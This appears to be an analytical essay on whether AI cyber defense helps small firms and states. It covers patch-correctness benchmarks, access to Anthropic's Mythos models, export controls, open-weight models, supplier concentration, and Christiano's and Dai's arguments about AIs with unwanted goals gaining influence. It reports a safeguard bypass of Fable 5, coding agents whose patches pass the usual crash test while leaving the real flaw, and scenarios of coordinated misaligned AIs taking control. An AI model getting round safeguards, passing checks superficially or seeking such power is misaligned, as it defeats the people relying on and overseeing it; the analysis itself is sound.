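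Knowing whether a repair is right is harder. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws for about $6,500, or $2.80 per attempt. The usual test is to check whether the input that used to crash the program still does, and the best agent passed it 97% of the time. *PatchBench* also tried other inputs that exploited the same flaw and checked that the program still did its normal job. The same agent passed all of these tests only 59% of the time. Many agents had added a check where the program crashed but left the mistake that caused the crash elsewhere in the code.

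The agents are improving. With the same supporting software, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 42% of the tasks and the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58%. But every agent failed the same 67 tasks, and Shen and colleagues found that raising the spending limit up to fivefold barely helped. Until agents are more reliable, someone has to pay a person to check their work, and cheaper AI doesn't lower that cost.

### Falling prices and rising standards

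In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches the score, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. At 13-fold a year, a $10,000 AI bill would fall to about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

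These price declines apply directly to defense only if the task stays the same. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five tests of math, science and games of skill, none of which measures security work. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites prices falling about 3-fold a year on one math test and 24-fold on another. It also found that running the most advanced models was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. A defender who needs a fixed level of AI therefore saves money, but one who must match an attacker's best model may pay more every year.

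Cheaper AI also saves little when people do most of the work. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI would have cut the combined cost of making and checking the repairs by only about 8%.

### How a small user gains

A small holder can benefit by running an AI tool in place of staff it can't afford, hiring a service that uses AI to protect many clients, or using shared software that others have repaired.

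Running its own tool is the only one of these that makes the holder more independent. A five-person firm could, for example, have an AI watch its network overnight and disconnect any computer that starts behaving strangely. Tests of code repair don't show whether an AI can do that job reliably. The firm would still need someone who can tell a real attack from a false alarm, and it may also depend on the model's supplier.

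A hosted service needs less from the client. Suppose ten analysts cost $980,000 a year and look after 100 clients, so each client pays $9,800. If AI lets the same team look after 1,000 clients, each pays $980. Some of the contest's finalists have moved toward hosted services. Theori, which placed third, now sells its system's services to businesses, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The client gets cheaper protection but can't provide it itself, and the provider may raise the price later if switching is difficult.

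Repairs to shared software reach the most people. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) notes that the programming language PHP powers nearly 70% of websites. A repair to PHP can protect a bakery's website as well as a bank's. After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to look for flaws in widely used software. By March 2026 they had found 83, in Android, Linux and more than two dozen other projects. DARPA paid $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, which is very little per user of the software.

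Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, is the best-documented example. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that 423 security bugs were fixed in April 2026. Mozilla had fixed 76 in March and about 21 a month in 2025, according to monthly figures reproduced by Willison. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. One bug that Mozilla disclosed was 20 years old.

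Finding the bugs had become much cheaper, but fixing them still took a large organization. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla had to build its own system for removing duplicate reports, tracking bugs and testing fixes. Employing 100 people full time for a month at an analyst's salary would cost about $820,000. A small firm could not pay for this, but it can get the fixes by installing a free update, which makes it safer but no more able to defend itself.

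We also can't tell how safe Firefox is from the number of fixes, because nobody knows how many bugs are left. Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the pace of fixes will stay high or fall as the bugs run out. A fall would be encouraging if models were still searching as much as before.

Shared repairs have the same free-riding problem as alliances. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm gets only part of the benefit when it finds a flaw in shared code, so firms may search too little. Many open-source projects have no reliable funding, and *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports warnings that AI coding tools are giving their maintainers more work to review. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers under growing stress even though hospitals, banks and transport companies depend on their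 software. A small holder that relies on these repairs has a reason to help pay for them, but its contribution will rarely decide whether they happen.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Because an attacker needs only one way in, repairing most of a program's flaws may not make it much safer. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one that remains. If the defender repairs 59 of them, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one of the other 41. Even if the defender repairs 97, the attacker has a 27% chance. Real systems are often safer than this because they have several layers of defense. Mozilla notes that an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over Firefox.

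AI has so far sped up finding software flaws more than fixing them. By May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the AI model Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and repair them. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of repairs for 97 of them, or 6%, according to its count on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists.

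That figure makes the backlog look worse than it was, because many of the reports were recent. Shen and colleagues cite an average of 52 days for software vendors to fix a flaw in 2021. Still, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

The workload kept growing through 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public that year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Most of the older flaws would have existed even if no one had found them, so software in general hasn't become twice as dangerous. But once a flaw is public, users who haven't updated are easier to attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves users less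 time to update.

This probably raises v, since defenders have to keep every extra system up to date. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos found. At an analyst's salary, they would cost $98 million a year. Hendrix and Faler also list outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration that may have come from rushed repairs. Aldasoro and colleagues expect defenders to spend more on computing power too, because they will have to respond to more frequent attacks.

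The burden may not fall mainly on small holders. A design firm that uses ordinary laptops and online services can let most of its software update itself, while a bank has to test each change against systems it built decades ago. If so, AI raises v more for the bank. A small factory or clinic with old, specialized equipment is worse off than the bank, because it also has to test each change but has fewer staff to do it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators of critical infrastructure often struggle to test or even install repairs on their customized equipment. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, partly because others couldn't get permission or thought their own staff were sufficient.

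Firms that write software may face further costs. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links AI coding tools to more security debt (known weaknesses not yet fixed) and more work keeping components up to date. Searching for flaws can also be expensive. An executive at Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on AI without realizing it and learn little. That would be at least 1% of the $5 million owner's wealth. Trail of Bits develops a cheaper alternative, so it has a reason to stress such cases.

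### Basic precautions and the strongest models

High prices and restricted access make it hard for small and medium-sized firms to rely on the strongest models. Security experts interviewed by Axios in June 2026 thought this mattered less than whether firms controlled who could reach their data, managed accounts properly and installed updates. About a quarter of the recorded incidents at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees involved an attacker exploiting a software flaw, so even a perfect tool for finding and repairing flaws would not prevent most of these incidents.

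Cheaper models can also find many flaws. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, said that companies without access to Mythos had found plenty of problems in their code using other models. The security company Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. These counts depend on who searched first and how hard each searched, so they don't prove that Aisle's system is better.

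Mozilla's experience supports the case for good basic design. It had earlier changed Firefox to block a whole class of attacks instead of fixing individual flaws. When Mozilla later reviewed the AI models' attempts, it found many that used this kind of attack, and all of them had failed.

Basic precautions still take staff time, and a consultant at PwC told Axios that many mid-sized firms lack the resources for them. The argument suggests that firms can manage with less advanced AI, but it doesn't show that AI has made the necessary staff cheaper. It also applies better to defense against ordinary criminals than against foreign intelligence services.

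### Drones and small states

Cheap drones have raised similar hopes for small states. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for roughly $2.7 billion, or about $600 each. Human pilots fly most of these drones, but software can steer some over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link.

Drones can also replace some expensive missiles. Interceptor drones that chase down Russia's long-range attack drones cost a few thousand dollars each. The attack drones cost tens of thousands, and a Patriot air defense missile costs about $4 million. In January 2026, the ministry said its forces were receiving more than 1,500 interceptor drones a day. At $3,000 each, a day's supply would cost about as much as one Patriot. But interceptor drones are too slow to stop ballistic missiles, so Ukraine still needs Patriots.

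Cheap drones mostly reduce the cost of each additional unit of defense. A state still needs radar, trained crews, workshops and a command system before its interceptors are much use, and those are largely fixed costs. An attacker can buy cheap drones too, so a defender may have to buy more of them every year. Ukraine has tens of millions of people, spent about a third of its national income on its military in 2024, and received large amounts of foreign aid. Its experience suggests that drones can help a medium-sized state resist a larger one, but not that a country the size of Estonia could do so alone.

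### A measurement that would settle the question

The best single measure of whether AI is helping small holders is what they spend on security plus what they lose to attacks, as a share of their assets. Both parts are needed because spending could fall if small holders gave up on protecting themselves, and losses could fall if they spent far too much. Researchers would need to compare the total across holders of different sizes and follow it for several years.

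A buyer can estimate F from two price quotes, and researchers could estimate it from survey figures for two sizes of holder. Suppose a later survey found that owners of $5 million paid 5% of that for protection, or $250,000, and owners of $100 million paid 3.1%, or $3.1 million. Protecting the extra $95 million would cost $2.85 million, so v would have risen from 0.5% to 3%. At that rate, $150,000 of the smaller owner's bill would be variable cost, so F would have fallen to the remaining $100,000. The survival threshold would then be $5 million.

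Real data would be harder to interpret. A survey that left out firms that had closed would miss the worst losses, and a small sample would miss rare disasters. Researchers should also count the owner's time, outages caused by faulty updates and the full cost of any protection that a government or large company provides for free. Because attacks change along with defenses, comparing one year with another can't isolate the effect of AI. A fairer test would give AI defenses to a random selection of small firms and compare their total costs with those of similar firms without them.

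Such a study should separate firms that run their own defenses from those that use a hosted service, because a fall in costs means something different for each. It could also include a supervised week in which some firms work without their outside provider, to measure how much protection they would have left.

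## Checking dependence on the few suppliers of strong defensive AI

A holder may be unable to get AI defense even when it is cheap, or may lose access to it later. Both problems arose in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the November version at $8 and $40, a 68% drop in seven months. But in April, only firms that Anthropic had chosen could buy the model.

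### Who got access first

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, so that defenders could search for flaws with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The twelve named participants were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. JPMorganChase, which could easily have paid, was therefore among the first to get the model, while the five-person design firm had no access to it.

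On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose organizations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it rules out nearly every small holder. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, so the 200 or so it had admitted were at most about one in a thousand of those.

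OpenAI relied more on checking who its users were. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security tasks, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed its checks. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing open-source software and critical infrastructure. An independent researcher had a better chance of getting access this way than through Project Glasswing, but a firm with no security staff gained little from either.

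Most governments had no access either, according to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and that the European Union had been offered access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access in the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

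### What outsiders gained from the fixes

Outsiders still benefited when participants repaired widely used software. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, it combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had repaired all of these flaws by the time Anthropic announced the project, so anyone could get the fixes by installing updates.

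Shared fixes don't help with software that only one organization uses. If a clinic paid a local programmer to write its booking system, nobody in Project Glasswing will look at it. The clinic needs its own access to strong defensive AI, or has to hire someone who has it.

### What anyone can get now

Access is much wider at the end of 2026. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but adds safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's generally available models can review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts, which covers much of what a small firm needs. For more sensitive work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers looser safeguards to applicants who pass its checks.

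| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

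An independent researcher with a passport, a phone and a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access. The design firm probably wouldn't qualify, because none of its five people regularly does security work. It could hire a company whose staff use the model on clients' behalf, though that company needs separate approval from Anthropic. The design firm would then depend on that company, which depends on Anthropic, which depends on the US government.

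Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Qualified people still have to approve any changes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, so the product doesn't remove the need for staff.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's special access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It has good reason to keep this power, since the same model can be used to attack. But this lets Anthropic judge its own dispute with the customer, and a defender it suspended by mistake might lose its best tool during a break-in.

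### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on June 9. On June 12, a US export control order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

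The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and blamed Anthropic for putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Still, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern, so customers lost the models without knowing why.

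Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

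The interruption probably did little damage. Customers had access to the two models for only three days, so few could have come to rely on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The same order would do far more harm to firms that had used an AI model for two years and laid off their analysts.

Anthropic wanted to keep selling and hadn't raised its price, but its own government stopped the sales, so this wasn't hold-up in the usual sense. A customer that had checked only Anthropic's prices, contract and reputation would have missed the danger.

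That danger remains. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad release in July. An executive order calls the government's review of new models voluntary, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration has not published the rules, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unknown whether the rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign ministry that wants to build its defenses on an American model therefore can't find out in advance when it might lose access.

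The United States avoids this position when it is the customer. Chatham House reports that on June 5, a week before the order against Anthropic, the administration told its agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.

### Aligning with a superpower or coordinating with one another

Nine days before the withdrawal, Chatham House set out a choice for middle powers, countries with substantial resources but far less AI than the United States or China. They could align with one of the two superpowers or coordinate with one another.

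The case for aligning with a superpower is that one of them will almost certainly make the next big advance in AI for cyber defense. A middle power can offer an American or Chinese company data, energy or favorable treatment in return for access. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got nationwide use of ChatGPT through OpenAI's program for partner countries. But Chatham House warned that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and the EU's experience soon supported the warning.

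Coordination would build on an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, the UK, Japan and Kenya. Chatham House wanted the network to share warnings and support teams that respond to attacks across borders. Countries could also bargain as a bloc with AI companies, which want their trust as customers, and set up emergency channels between the superpowers in places such as Switzerland or Singapore. These steps would help in a crisis, but they wouldn't give the countries a strong AI model. The small populations in Spolaore's model could pool weapons they already had, whereas these countries have no such AI to pool.

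So far, governments have aligned with the United States more than they have coordinated with each other. At a summit in mid-June, while the export controls were in force, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Later that month, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. It had 24 signatories by September, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the American research institute Brookings. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that provides for five working groups on protecting these supplies, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

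Aligning with the United States may make it harder for middle powers to coordinate with each other. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, revealed by Reuters in August, that would tell countries they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The letter was aimed immediately at a Chinese-led organization, but its wording could also cover a group of middle powers. Reuters could not determine when or whether the department would send it.

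In April, the UK said it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But most of the money has gone into separate projects. In July, the EU invited bids to build up to seven large AI computing centers, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion that it hopes to attract from investors. The total is about $35 billion, a twentieth of what five American companies may spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. Japan's Noetra project has 44 investors and plans to train its own models for robots and industry, but it would use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so it too is exposed to US export controls.

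*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends that countries find some part of the AI supply chain that the United States can't do without. Europe, Japan and South Korea already make machines, materials and memory chips that American companies need. Brookings agrees that this mutual dependence encourages restraint but advises against using it as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. The advice is of limited use to a small state like Estonia, which has no such product. Estonia can gain some leverage by joining a bloc with countries that have one, if they are willing to risk a dispute with Washington over Estonia's access.

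### Open-weight models as an independent defense

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. This loss of control worries governments, but small holders need it, because nobody can switch off a copy they already have.

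Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by a few months. That lag can matter a good deal, since Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench and its successor, Mythos 5.2, scored 76.3%. The lag in security work is hard to measure precisely because each company's score on that test comes from different tasks.

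The gap may hardly matter for routine work. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon method. But the flaws in those tests were fairly easy, so the result is little evidence of how the models compare on difficult ones.

Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights on November 4. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by December 3 it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and that its predecessor scored 33%.

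Removing these skills doubled the share of the test that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. Defenders lose the skills too, and they need to know how an attack works to confirm that a flaw is real. Someone with the weights could probably train some of the missing skills back in, given money and expertise. A criminal group could spread the expense over thousands of victims, while a small firm would bear it to protect one network. Even so, a defender with the weakened model is far better equipped than one who had the best Moonshot model a year earlier.

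A small holder is at no disadvantage in software against criminals who use the same open models. But an intelligence service with a better closed model can find flaws that the holder's model misses, so the gap between open and closed models matters most to small states and to firms with secrets.

In shared software, the gap between closed and open models can help small holders. Suppose closed models can find a flaw in January and open models can't find it until July. If Project Glasswing's participants find it in January and the repair takes two months, everyone who installs updates is protected from it by March, before criminals with open models can find it. But nobody searches the clinic's booking system with a closed model during those six months. The clinic and the criminals will both become able to find its flaws in July, so the clinic should have someone scan the system as soon as a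 better open model comes out.

A small holder that owns a model's weights still depends partly on others. The largest models need computers that a five-person firm wouldn't own, so it would probably rent them. But several companies can host the same open model, so the firm can switch easily, which limits what any one of them can charge. The holder also depends on developers to keep publishing new versions, and it can't easily tell whether a model contains hidden weaknesses. A power grid operator or an army may rule out the best open models because it distrusts Chinese software.

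### When one supplier fails for everyone

A supplier can also fail by accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and often couldn't restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Six days later, about 3% of the affected security software was still offline.

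Those machines were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million. If a company of Delta's size couldn't get better terms, a small holder shouldn't count on compensation.

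Failures that hit everyone at once are also hard to insure within a pool. Suppose each of the twenty owners in the running example has a 2% chance each year of losing its AI defense for a week, at a cost of $250,000. If they use twenty unrelated suppliers, the chance that four or more fail in the same year is less than one in a thousand, and a common fund of $750,000 would nearly always be enough. If all twenty use the same supplier, the average yearly loss is the same, but one year in fifty they lose $5 million together, which is as much as any one of them owns.

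AI adds the risk of a shared blind spot. If thousands of firms check their code with the same model and it always overlooks a certain kind of mistake, an attacker who discovers this can use it against all of them. A second supplier may not help. Shen and colleagues tested different AI agents and found that they often failed on the same flaws.

A holder outside the United States can compare its fallbacks by asking which failures each would survive.

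| What goes wrong | Would a second American supplier help? | Would an open-weight model help, if already downloaded? |
|---|---|---|
| The main supplier has an outage or suspends the customer | Yes | Yes |
| The US government restricts one company's models | Probably | Yes |
| The US government bars foreigners from all strong models | No | Yes |
| Developers stop publishing new weights | Yes | Yes, but less each year |
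| Most models overlook the same kind of flaw | Not much | Not much |

People who understand the network are the best protection against the last of these, but they are what small holders find hardest to afford.

A fallback has a fixed cost of its own. Suppose keeping an open-weight model ready, with computers to run it and somebody who knows how, costs $200,000 a year. An owner of $5 million would spend 4% of its holdings on this each year, which is most of what the holdings earn. Twenty such owners could share the fallback for $10,000 each, or 0.2%. But if they all have the same main supplier, they will all need the fallback on the same day, so they should buy enough capacity for everyone or agree beforehand who gets to use it first.

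## Judging whether many independent shares can last when AI is everywhere

Suppose every owner had a loyal AI as good as anyone else's, and no supplier could switch it off. A small holder could then copy whatever a larger rival did. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined when copying is enough to keep a share of influence. He wanted to know whether people could keep control of the future if some AI systems had goals that people don't share.

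The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for. "Stealing" is a term from game theory. The group doesn't need to spy, because its own AI can work out a good strategy the same way the rival's AI does.

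### Ninety-nine groups against one

In Christiano's example, AIs with unwanted goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AIs, all hundred players are in the same position. Each should end up with 1% on average, so people should keep 99%.

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Taylor's players divide a fixed total, and each player's share depends only on what everyone does, not on who they are. If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows its rival's strategy, it can form k − 1 groups as large as the rival, each of which uses that strategy independently. Every group then expects as much as the rival, so the rival can expect no more than 1/k of the total.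 If the coalition has 99% of the players, k is 100 and the rival can expect no more than 1%.

The proof requires groups as large as the rival. If a rival has 20% of the resources and a million small holders share the other 80%, the small holders have to form four groups with 20% each. The four groups don't need to coordinate with one another, but each must be as well organized internally as the rival.

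A small holder that stays alone gets no such guarantee, because Taylor also proved that a majority can sometimes take nearly everything. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and only those who picked the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, while an outsider has a 1% chance of picking it.

A majority can end up with less than its size suggests. Three players out of five make up 60%, but the theorem guarantees them only half. The discussion of Taylor's proof led to a game where half is also the most they can get. Five players start with a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular color loses their dollar, and the others split all $5. If two players agree to choose different colors, the other three can never finish with more than $2.50 between them.

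Copying is also harder in practice than in the proof. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so a landlocked country can't copy an island's navy. Christiano adds that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the reverse. For example, a large group can gain by dealing mainly with people who share its aims, but a small holder that did the same would cut itself off from most of the world.

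Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. However, the argument was about a majority facing a small rival, and a small holder is in the rival's position.

Being small has some advantages when the total isn't fixed. In the comments on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden notes that a small group benefits as much as a large one from efforts to prevent human extinction but has less reason to contribute. A reckless group with 1% of resources could also threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything, and a majority with more to lose couldn't make the same threat. But such threats would give everyone else a reason to police small holders. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks such policing might one day be necessary everywhere, if it turns out to be physically possible for someone with few resources to destroy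 everything.

### When a rival coordinates better

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The ninth, which he credits to Wei Dai, is a problem for any pool of small holders. AIs may have goals that are easy to state exactly, so several of them could agree on a compromise and pursue it together, while people often don't yet know what they want. A coalition of AIs with 1% of the world's resources might then be far more efficient than any group of people with 1%, and people couldn't form 99 groups to match it.

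One proposed remedy is a lottery in which people pool their resources and one of them wins control of the whole pool. In the running example, twenty owners with $5 million each could hold a lottery for all $100 million. Each would have a one-in-twenty chance of winning, so the average holding would still be $5 million, and the winner could afford its own defense. This preserves each owner's influence on average, but it leaves nineteen owners with nothing and reduces twenty independent shares to one. Christiano suggests collecting the resources first and drawing the winner much later, which would give members time to agree on what any winner must do for the rest.

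Members could instead act together and divide the gains fairly, perhaps with votes that can block some uses of the pooled resources. This keeps all twenty shares but requires someone to run the pool. Christiano thinks such arrangements work well enough among people who have similar preferences or trust one another. Dai replied that coordination might stay hard even in the long run. The medieval leagues of cities support Dai's doubt, since they had enough soldiers and money but couldn't govern themselves well enough to use them.

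Small holders may also have a smaller share of their income left to invest. In another of Christiano's examples, AIs hold 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on gaining future influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs. The AIs could end up with about 10% of the influence. An owner whose income barely covers food and rent has the same disadvantage against a rich one, even if both have equally good AIs.

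### Whether AI removes the limit on size

As Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, copies of one AI that all serve the same person would avoid most of the costs of coordinating people with different aims. Those costs grow faster than the number of people, so avoiding most of them would let rivals get much larger.

This would remove the coordination term from the cost function for protection. An owner of $10 billion paid 1.51% of its holdings a year, including one percentage point for coordination. Without coordination costs, the owner would pay 0.51%, about a third of what a $100 million pool pays.

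Dai expects some countries to go further and put their whole economy under one AI that serves a leader or a small group. Countries that refused to do the same would fall behind unless they had some other advantage.

In the comments on Dai's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that laws already stop many profitable mergers and that AI wouldn't remove those laws. He also argued that large organizations have problems loyalty can't solve. In his experience of big companies, the difficulty was that the overall plan was too large and complex for an employee to understand. Dai answered that each division could run almost like a separate company, with the chief executive stepping in only where coordination would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are probably the larger problem.

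Shah and Dai disagreed more about whether competition would force countries to centralize. Shah accepted that the threat of war would push them toward it, but pointed out that without that threat, a country with an inefficient economy doesn't disappear. Dai replied that such a country would survive but fall further behind, until it had little say in how the future turned out. Both can be right, because a country can keep its territory while its influence shrinks. Dai also acknowledged that predicting from theory is risky, since many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets.

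The argument came up again in December 2025, in the comments on *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar's post announcing *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar 2025). That piece describes how AI might give a small group control over everyone else. A commenter said it had left out Dai's argument, and Hadshar gave several reasons to doubt the argument. Many specialized AI systems might outperform copies of one system, which could be less inventive and might all fail in the same way. More importantly, Hadshar thought economies of scale would lead to extreme concentration only if one side also had much better AI. If many countries had similar AI and all learned that a single system should run everything, no country would have a reason to pull ahead.

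This is a good reply to the fear that one country will dominate, at least among countries of similar size. It is less reassuring for small holders, because Luxembourg with the same AI as the United States would still have a far smaller economy to defend itself with. And if each country put its economy under a single system, power inside each country could become much more concentrated even though the balance between countries stayed the same.

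### How many units could defend themselves

We can estimate how many independent units the world could hold when adequate defense must keep pace with a rival's resources. Suppose the largest rival has 20% of world income. That is realistic for a large country, since Hadshar reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%.

Suppose also that adequate defense costs a hundredth of the rival's income, or 0.2% of world income, and that no independent unit can spend more than half its income on defense. Each unit then needs at least 0.4% of world income, so the 80% that the rival doesn't have can support at most 200 units.

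In general, the largest possible number of units is

N = s(1 − R)/(cR)

where R is the rival's share of world income, c is the cost of adequate defense as a fraction of the rival's income, and s is the largest share of its own income that a unit can spend on defense.

| Rival's share of world income | Cost of defense, as a fraction of rival's income | Most a unit can spend | Smallest viable unit | Most units possible |
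|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/100 | 50% | 0.4% of world income | 200 |
| 20% | 1/100 | 10% | 2% | 40 |
| 40% | 1/100 | 50% | 0.8% | 75 |
| 20% | 1/10,000 | 50% | 0.004% | 20,000 |
| 20% | 1/10,000 | 10% | 0.02% | 4,000 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that the rest of the world divides its income into units of exactly the smallest viable size. Spending half of all income on defense is also hard to sustain. If 10% is more realistic, the limit falls from 200 units to 40.

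The number of units also falls faster than their combined share of income. If the rival grows from 20% to 40% of world income, everyone else's share falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. But the number of units this income can support falls from 200 to 75, because each unit needs a bigger defense and there is less income to pay for it.

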